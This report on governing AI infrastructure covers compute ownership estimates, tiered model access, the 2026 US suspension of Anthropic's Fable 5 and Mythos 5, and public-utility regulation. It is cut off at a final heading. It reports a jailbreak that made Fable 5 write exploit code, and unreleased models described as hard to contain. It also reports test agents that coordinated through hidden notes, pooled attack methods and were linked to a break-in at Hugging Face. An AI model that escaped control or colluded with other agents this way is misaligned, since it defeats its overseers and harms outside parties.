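# Governance models for shared AI infrastructure: public, corporate and open access

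## What AI infrastructure consists of and who controls it now

AI infrastructure consists of the resources needed to build and run artificial intelligence: electricity and land, specialised chips and the data centres that house them, training data, trained models, and the online services through which most people use those models. Debates over its governance concern who should control these resources, who may use them, and on what terms. A few American companies now own most of the world's AI computing hardware. As recently as 2019, governments and universities owned more of the known AI supercomputers than companies did.

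The same problem arose before AI with railways, electricity grids and telephone networks, which were costly facilities that many people depended on and few could build. Much of the vocabulary of the present debate comes from the law and economics of these industries, and some comes from research on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users manage together.

### The layers

Energy and sites form the bottom layer of AI infrastructure. A data centre needs land, cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) reported the International Energy Agency's finding that power supply barely keeps up with the growth of AI data centres.

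The next layer is the hardware. Training and running a large model takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, many of which can happen at once, and certain chips do this far faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia designs most of these chips. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium, and in China Huawei makes a line called Ascend. People in the field call the processing capacity of such chips "compute" and measure it in chips or chip-hours. Because one chip may do several times the work of another, Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI, converts them all to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.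 The ratings are theoretical maximums, and real performance varies with the job.

Training data are the text, images, code and other records from which a model learns. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the data well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run and alter the model. Producing the file is the expensive part. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate. Some developers publish their weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models with published weights have trailed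 the best models with unpublished weights by about four months since January 2026.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a service, such as a chat application, or software that sends requests to the model through an API, a connection over the network. With API access, the weights stay with the provider, who can meter, filter or end the use. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

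### Rival and excludable goods

How people can share a good depends largely on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable when it is easy to keep people from using it.

A private good is both rival and excludable. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can, and the baker can keep it until someone pays. Markets work well for such goods.

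A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A flood defence protects one house without reducing the protection of the next, and its builder has no cheap way to exclude a household that refused to contribute. Private sellers therefore find it hard to collect payment and tend to supply too little.

A common-pool resource is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and it is hard to keep people from using it. Fish in the sea are an example. Economists predict overuse where no rules limit what each person takes.

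The fourth combination is a good that is excludable but not rival, such as a subscription television channel. Economists call it a club good.

| Layer | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and sites | Yes. A grid connection or a plot that serves one data centre cannot serve another. | Yes, through land title and supply contracts. The air and water around a site are much harder to fence off. |
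| Chips and data centres | Yes. An hour on a chip goes to one job or another. | Yes. The owner decides who gets an account. |
| Training data | No. Any number of developers can learn from the same text. | In part. A company can lock up a private archive; keeping people from copying public web pages is harder. |
| Model weights | No. A copy leaves the original intact. | Yes while the developer keeps them secret, and hardly at all once it has published them. |
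| Services | Yes, since every answer occupies chips. | Yes, through accounts, prices and filters. |

Unpublished weights are thus a club good, and publishing them makes them close to a public good. Which kind of good they are depends as much on the law and the owner's choices as on physics. A developer can publish secret weights at any time, but publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies.

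Anyone can copy a model's weights without depriving others of them, but running the model takes up chips that others could use. The literature sometimes blurs this difference. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that large models and the compute that trains them should count as public infrastructure, and describes them as "rival in production, non-rival in inference". However, only the weights are non-rival, because inference competes with other work for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to answering users. Customers also compete with each other for chips, which raises prices. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put that year's rise in the price of a chip-hour at about 30%, and named purchases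 by Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. A university that downloads a very large model for free still has to find and pay for machines to run it.

By these definitions, compute is an ordinary private good. Data centre operators can refuse access, so the overuse that economists predict for open fisheries does not arise unless operators give away chip-hours without limits. This classification does not determine who should own the machines. School places and hospital beds are also rival and excludable, and many governments provide both.

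### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google well ahead of the other four, with a quarter of the world total. That is equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and most of it is in chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total.

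Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the remaining owners. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, are probably the largest group. Others include businesses that buy chips for their own use and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Nvidia also sells to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in the national interest. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than governments appear to own most of them.

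In a separate Epoch AI dataset on individual supercomputers, which goes further back, the private share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Public capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year over that time, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind these figures, counts a machine as public if a government body or a university owns it. It counts a machine as mixed if ownership is joint, or if a private project drew more than a quarter of its funding from a government. Public bodies can also rent time on private machines, so their share of use may be larger than their share of ownership.

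### How good the estimates are

Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. Its researchers first infer how many chips each designer has sold from reported revenue and from press and analyst reports of prices. They then divide the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half is split. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. The researchers check such shares against the buyers' capital spending. If Meta had accounted for the same 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 as in 2024, Nvidia's portion of Meta's fast-growing budget would have fallen. The researchers thought this implausible for a company building AI data centres so quickly, so they raised the figure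 to about 13%. They credit Google and Amazon with the chips those companies design for themselves. A simulation then draws many possible values for each uncertain quantity, and the published figure is the median result.

This method has several limitations. It counts a chip from roughly when the vendor books the sale, weeks or months before the chip is in use. If the lag is three months, as Epoch AI assumes, perhaps 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The method also assigns jointly owned data centres to one company by informal judgement. It covers chips from only five designers, and there is less evidence on Oracle than on the other four hyperscalers.

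Epoch AI has already revised its figures once. It first announced a hyperscaler share of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In April 2026 it found that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, which had inflated the world total by around 5% (Epoch AI, 2026). An error of that size is roughly enough to explain the gap between two-thirds and 71%. Epoch AI also added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China that month. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the supercomputer data on China as a lower bound, because coverage is poor and China discloses little.

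The 80% figure rests on a much smaller sample, covering only 10 to 20% of the world's supercomputer capacity, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. The sample probably undercounts private systems, since companies publish less about their systems than public owners do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says the true shift to private ownership may be larger than the data show.

More recent figures measure somewhat different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that the quarterly additions to the world's AI compute double every nine months, and that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The country shares were calculated from customs records. The similarity between 71% and 72% is a coincidence, because the five hyperscalers also build abroad and other companies own many chips in the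 United States.

The latest firm ownership figures are for the end of 2025, and there are reasons not to extend the upward trend beyond then. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Google's chips, called TPUs, are also becoming harder to assign to an owner. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, by the count in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It planned to sell some directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, and if it does, counting every TPU as Google's will overstate Google's share.

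### Owning, renting and controlling

The companies best known for AI models mostly rent the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs. In the table below, the estimates of use at the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
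| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

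The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the compute then running. The rest went to recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, image and video models, smaller developers and many other uses. Ownership of compute is therefore much more concentrated than its use, at least among these developers. Epoch AI expects the difference to narrow because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

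Computing capacity can be leased through several companies before it reaches its user. According to the notes in Epoch AI's supercomputer data, Oracle is expected to lease the cluster for one phase of a large site at Abilene, Texas, and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Companies may also rent capacity to their competitors. Google develops its own models and rents chips to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also took over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor. SpaceX's prospectus gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out, so a rival developer can end Anthropic's use of those machines.

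Anthropic's prospectus illustrates how much an AI company can rely on renting. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus also includes plans for the company to have its own data centres.

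Owning or renting AI chips does not settle who controls them. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and OpenAI cannot move those chips from serving Microsoft's customers to research. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves them out of OpenAI's total, although they may amount to as much as a quarter of the compute OpenAI rents directly. Governments can also exert control without owning or renting anything. After the United States tightened its export rules on Nvidia's H20 chip, official sales to China paused, and Huawei became the leading source of AI compute there, at least by rated performance.

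If regulators imposed access duties on the owners of data centres, those duties would bind Amazon and Google directly but would reach Anthropic only through the companies that rent it computing capacity. Duties on developers would bind Anthropic but miss the cloud companies that decide which developers get chips.

### Five positions and the questions that divide them

Some people would leave control with the companies, arguing that whoever builds and runs a powerful model is best placed to screen its users and to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Others accept private ownership but want the law to treat the owners like railways or electricity suppliers, requiring them to serve customers on fair and equal terms. Advocates of public provision want governments or other public bodies to own or buy compute and to fund models for purposes that the market neglects. Supporters of open release want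 developers to publish weights so that anyone can run, study and change a model without asking permission. A fifth group would give shared resources to defined communities of users, who would set and revise the rules themselves.

These positions can be combined, and Lovén argues that some work badly alone, because open weights without public compute leave power with whoever owns the chips, and public compute that only buys access to closed models turns the body that distributes it into a new gatekeeper.

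Most of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether public computing can reach a useful scale when the public share of known capacity has fallen to about 15% and a single developer signs leases for hundreds of billions of dollars. The second concerns safety, on which supporters of company control and of open release disagree most sharply, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The third, which all five camps have to answer, is who is accountable for harm, and to whom, under the arrangement they favour. The fourth is how much infrastructure the climate, water supplies and power grids can bear, whoever owns it.

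## The case for company control of access

Under company control, a developer sells API access to its model and decides who may use it and for what. Most of the strongest models reach the public this way. The arrangement's main defenders are the developers, who argue that they pay for the infrastructure, know their models better than anyone else does, and can cut off a user or withdraw a whole model when something goes wrong. The American government relied on that last ability in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everybody.

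### What the companies argue

Private money funds most of the build-out, and leases as large as Anthropic's make sense only if the company can charge for what the machines produce. A developer that published its weights would let any cloud company sell the same model without paying to train it. By keeping the weights and choosing its customers, a developer can earn money even from a model it considers too dangerous to offer to everyone. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, called this "selective access" and described it as the strategy the leading developers are converging on for the models most capable at hacking.

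The need to repay investors explains why developers charge for access. It is a weaker argument for letting them choose their customers, since railways and power companies also have investors, and the law often requires them to serve everyone.

The argument that developers know their own systems best bears more directly on safety. A developer has the model, the filters around it and the records of how people use both. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards against cybersecurity misuse in the month before the model's launch by moving staff from other teams. The company also worked with the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to do such work without the company's cooperation.

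API access also lets the developer act on what it learns after release, by tightening a filter, closing an account or switching the model off.

### How a company controls access

Customers first accept terms of use, a contract that lists forbidden uses and lets the company end the service. A contract can't prevent misuse by itself, so the company also needs to see what its customers do. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, which lets its staff study attempts to bypass the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

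For sensitive work, the company may also check who the customer is. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems against attack. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explains that it vets applicants and relaxes some filters for those it approves. Anyone who stole such an account would gain its privileges, so OpenAI requires individual users of its most permissive models to adopt stronger log-in protection. Organisations may instead attest that their own log-in systems resist phishing.

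Anthropic's most important filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and the model's answer, and block whatever looks dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss dangerous ones, so their designers have to choose which mistake they prefer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The margin causes some legitimate work to be refused, and many users complained.

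The margin matters because people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. A narrow jailbreak may get a user only into the margin, where the answers are probably harmless. The company thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible and aims to make serious jailbreaks hard to find and to detect them quickly.

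Companies can also refuse service by region. They can use a network or billing address to estimate a user's location, but they cannot determine the user's citizenship from either.

Companies can combine these tools by offering tiers of access. In May 2026, OpenAI offered three. The ordinary GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards. Approved defenders get GPT-5.5 with filters that allow most defensive work, such as examining malicious software or checking that a fix has closed a security hole. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses the fewest requests, and OpenAI offers it in a limited preview for specialised jobs such as authorised attacks on a client's own systems. According to The Decoder, the filters are relaxed because a researcher may have to reproduce a known flaw to fix it, and standard filters get in the way.

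The top tier in this scheme is hardly more capable than the others. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and does not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. These programmes therefore largely control who can use a model with fewer restrictions. The more drastic option is to keep a model for internal use only.

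### From the first tiers to the June order

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws it judged too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to a limited group of invited companies and institutions, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers could obtain anything similar. Organisations outside the scheme spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

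Anthropic was already at odds with the government. It had sought limits on how the armed forces could use its models, and when contract talks failed, the Pentagon in March declared the company a supply chain risk. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. The two sides went to court over it.

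Meanwhile the administration, which had come to office promising to free AI from regulation, began to take an interest in who could use the new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper itself. News also broke that day that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let officials test their models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to coordinate the tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

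President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with several steps:

- Officials develop a secret set of tests for a model's ability in cybersecurity, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
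- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into that class.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
- The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

All of this was voluntary. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model, and it gave nobody a right to sue over how officials carried it out. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Still, the third and fourth steps gave officials a role in a decision that companies had previously made alone.

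Around the same time, Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments. After weeks of talks, it also offered the European Union access.

### The dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with a wide safety margin, went to the general public.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick relied on export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive technology to other countries. These rules also apply within the United States, where letting a foreign national use controlled technology can count as a "deemed export".

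The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers late that evening (Kahn, 2026). Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

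The government was concerned about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also rents chips to Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order but rejected the reasoning. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

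Anthropic's later tests supported its view that the danger was small. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Most of the public detail on the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to present it as minor, and the government did not explain its technical case in the letter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

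Negotiations lasted two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). An unnamed source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would benefit. All of these organisations were American. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) notes that the administration did not disclose how or on what grounds it had vetted them.

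OpenAI was also under pressure. After a request from the administration, it announced the same Friday that only government-approved partners would get its new GPT-5.6 at first. Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety tests but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. His letter, quoted by Cybersecurity News in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for deemed exports. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing capacity for testing and research.

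| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, with talks under way on others |

### What the dispute did to the argument

The shutdown gives defenders of company control some support. Anthropic withdrew a model from a vast number of users in a few hours, changed its safeguards and restored it with a specific weakness fixed. A developer that had published the model's weights could not have done this. The jailbreak gives less support to the claim that a developer knows its own model best, since another company's researchers reported it after Anthropic had spent months preparing.

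The dispute also showed how far a company's control depends on its home government. Ten days after the president had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, a cabinet member used older powers to much the same effect. OpenAI also limited a release at the administration's request, though it had no record of quarrels with the Pentagon like Anthropic's, which suggests that the case was more than a personal feud. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by the security researcher Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that governments can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

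Foreign customers bore this risk without any say in it. The European Union lost its newly offered access to Mythos within days. British, French and Japanese users of Fable 5 had done nothing to cause the order, and their governments had no part in the decision. Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI at a summit but reached no firm conclusion. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which international partners could have Mythos 5.

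Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Such a promise may deter a government or win damages later, but it is little help when an order takes effect. Anthropic disagreed with Lutnick's order but obeyed it the same day.

Hurel expects such cut-offs to push other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, including Chinese ones. If so, using company control for national security could shrink the share of the world's AI that American companies and officials control. Chatham House adds that the restrictions kept allied safety institutes from studying the models, which weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

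### The rules since July

On 4 August, officials showed a finished framework for the process that the June order called for to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the officials did not plan to publish it. Outsiders learned what they know of the contents from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

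According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. During a government review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release. The framework does not cover open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that developers of open models disagree about whether being excluded helps them, because they avoid a review but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

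Critics soon complained about the secrecy itself. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the White House had not let companies scan or photograph the document, so even those invited worked largely from memory, and the final version contained no procedure for reporting incidents to the public. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, used nearly the same words in October, when the text was still unpublished and outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from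 sharing models with foreign governments.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would give a civilian body oversight of advanced models. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that the public could see and question that body's decisions, but cannot do so with decisions made inside the national security agencies.

The most concrete new rule covers remote use of advanced chips. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), released it on 15 November, effective 19 November, to stop customers from renting abroad what they may not import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence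 requirements for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned customers. This rule is less likely to end in a shutdown for everyone, because a data centre can look up a client's corporate parent far more easily than Anthropic could establish each user's nationality.

On 3 December, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord between them, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord, which was reported separately, is nonbinding.

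### Criteria and appeal

Critics of tiered access rarely object to the tiers themselves. Hurel accepts that there are good reasons to vet experts and give them fuller versions of a model, but she objects that companies answer to nobody for how they decide who gets access. She asks "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" they exclude people. Some security researchers who have been admitted said they do not know exactly what kind of access they have, or how much freedom it gives them to test a model.

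A firm that sells security services could be at a commercial disadvantage if its rivals can use Mythos 5 and it cannot, because they may find flaws and build products that it cannot match. A developer that grants access by invitation may overlook a hospital or a small water company. In early June, Anthropic was preparing a formal programme to decide who gets its less restricted models, but had given no date for it.

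OpenAI expects to admit more people as it becomes better at verifying who they are, which systems they are working on and whether they have permission. It has published the purpose of each tier and invites applications, which is more than an invitation-only scheme offers. However, its account of the programme does not describe any way for rejected applicants to appeal.

Anthropic has directed most of its reply at the government. It wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it wants the same binding rules for all leading developers. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it assists, how little effort it takes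 to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was.

These proposals would constrain decisions to recall a model, but they would not help a hospital that a company has refused access. Anthropic's demand for clear and fair procedures is hard to reconcile with an invitation-only scheme, and Altman's objection to a government picking customers raises the question of why OpenAI should pick them. The companies can fairly reply that they bear the consequences of a mistake and know what their models can do. They could still publish their criteria or let an outsider review a refusal.

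### Models that stay inside the company

A company that keeps a model internal does not need to set access tiers, because no customers can use it. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had reportedly proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were seriously debating whether to reserve future models of this kind for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

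OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements which could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, but also that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Events earlier in the year support this. Unreleased models at OpenAI were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. According to Nolan, two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced it back to early May. Software agents testing an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned security tasks and begun to leave notes for each other in an internal code store. Over time the notes became a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. Terms of use, identity checks and tiers gave no protection because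 they guard against customers, and no customer was involved.

The August framework addresses internal use only by limiting employees' access during a review. It does not appear to cover the months before a company submits a model, and a company that never intends to release a model may have no reason to submit it.

Mills describes one course in which the leading companies would keep their most capable models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The companies would then choose which problems those models work on, as well as who may buy the results. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

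## The case for private ownership under public-utility rules

Under public-utility rules, companies keep their data centres and models, but the law limits whom they may turn away and what terms they may set. Supporters want these rules for AI because a few companies own most of the computing capacity, and some of them also sell models that compete with their customers' models. The rules would also give customers some grounds for appeal if a developer refuses to serve them.

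### The railway comparison

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, though she soon softened her position. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) responded by citing the history of American railways. From 1862 the government gave railway companies public land along their tracks and lent them money at low interest. In return it secured cheap rates for its own freight, but nothing for anyone else. Farmers in towns served by only one railway could pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short haul as shippers paid for a longer haul where railways competed. Congress stepped in only in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to stop "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage". Brookings concludes that any public money for AI infrastructure should carry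 a duty of open and fair access from the start.

The commentary wrongly counts computing capacity as a non-rival good, which weakens its comparison. When data centres are full, some users have to wait, and a duty of equal access mostly determines which ones.

### Why antitrust law may not be enough

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the legal case at length. They divide the industry into chips, clouds, models and applications, and find that the same companies increasingly operate in several layers. A company that owns a cloud or a model can charge outside developers more than its own division, give its own products the newest model early, or copy a customer's product. It can also make leaving expensive through long contracts and fees for moving data out ("egress fees"). Investors who expect such treatment may stay out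 of the market.

American antitrust law offers limited help. In a 2009 Supreme Court case, internet providers that bought wholesale lines from AT&T, and competed with it for customers, argued that AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little, that nobody could compete. The Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, and so no duty to sell on fair terms. An older doctrine would require a monopolist to share an "essential facility" that rivals cannot feasibly copy, but the Court has never endorsed it. Antitrust cases also address one company at a time, after the harm has occurred. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules that apply in advance.

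### What each rule would require

An equal-terms rule lets a company run a cloud and a model business together, provided it treats outside customers as it treats its own division. Older utility law made companies publish their prices and forbade them to charge anything else. Published prices would reveal less about how an AI provider treats its customers. *The Inference Bottleneck*, a February 2026 paper on competition law, lists ways to favour a customer without changing the advertised price, such as putting a rival further back in the queue, limiting how many requests it may send, or withholding a model's latest version. The paper proposes regular audits, standard tests of the service that different buyers receive, and fast settlement of disputes. Only "similarly situated" buyers could demand the same terms, so a start-up renting ten chips for a week could not insist on the price of a developer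 renting 100,000 for years.

A duty to serve requires a provider to serve everyone who seeks its service, with limited exceptions. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a report that Nvidia preferred not to allocate many scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it directly. A duty to serve would forbid a provider from refusing customers for that reason.

Structural separation forbids a company from owning both businesses. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, with one exception. A similar law for clouds and models would make Google give up one or the other, and might also count Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies keep designing chips for their own clouds for now, since that may bring technical benefits. They favour separation partly because it is easy to enforce.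 A regulator can easily find out what a company owns, but to prove unfair treatment it may need evidence from customers who are afraid to complain about their supplier.

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. Telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Similarly, a common API would let a developer replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rewriting its product, and common cloud standards would let the developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another.

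Finally, a regulator can limit prices, usually to a level that covers costs and a reasonable return on capital. Without a limit, a provider could charge a price nobody can pay and still meet its duty to serve.

### Dividing scarce chips

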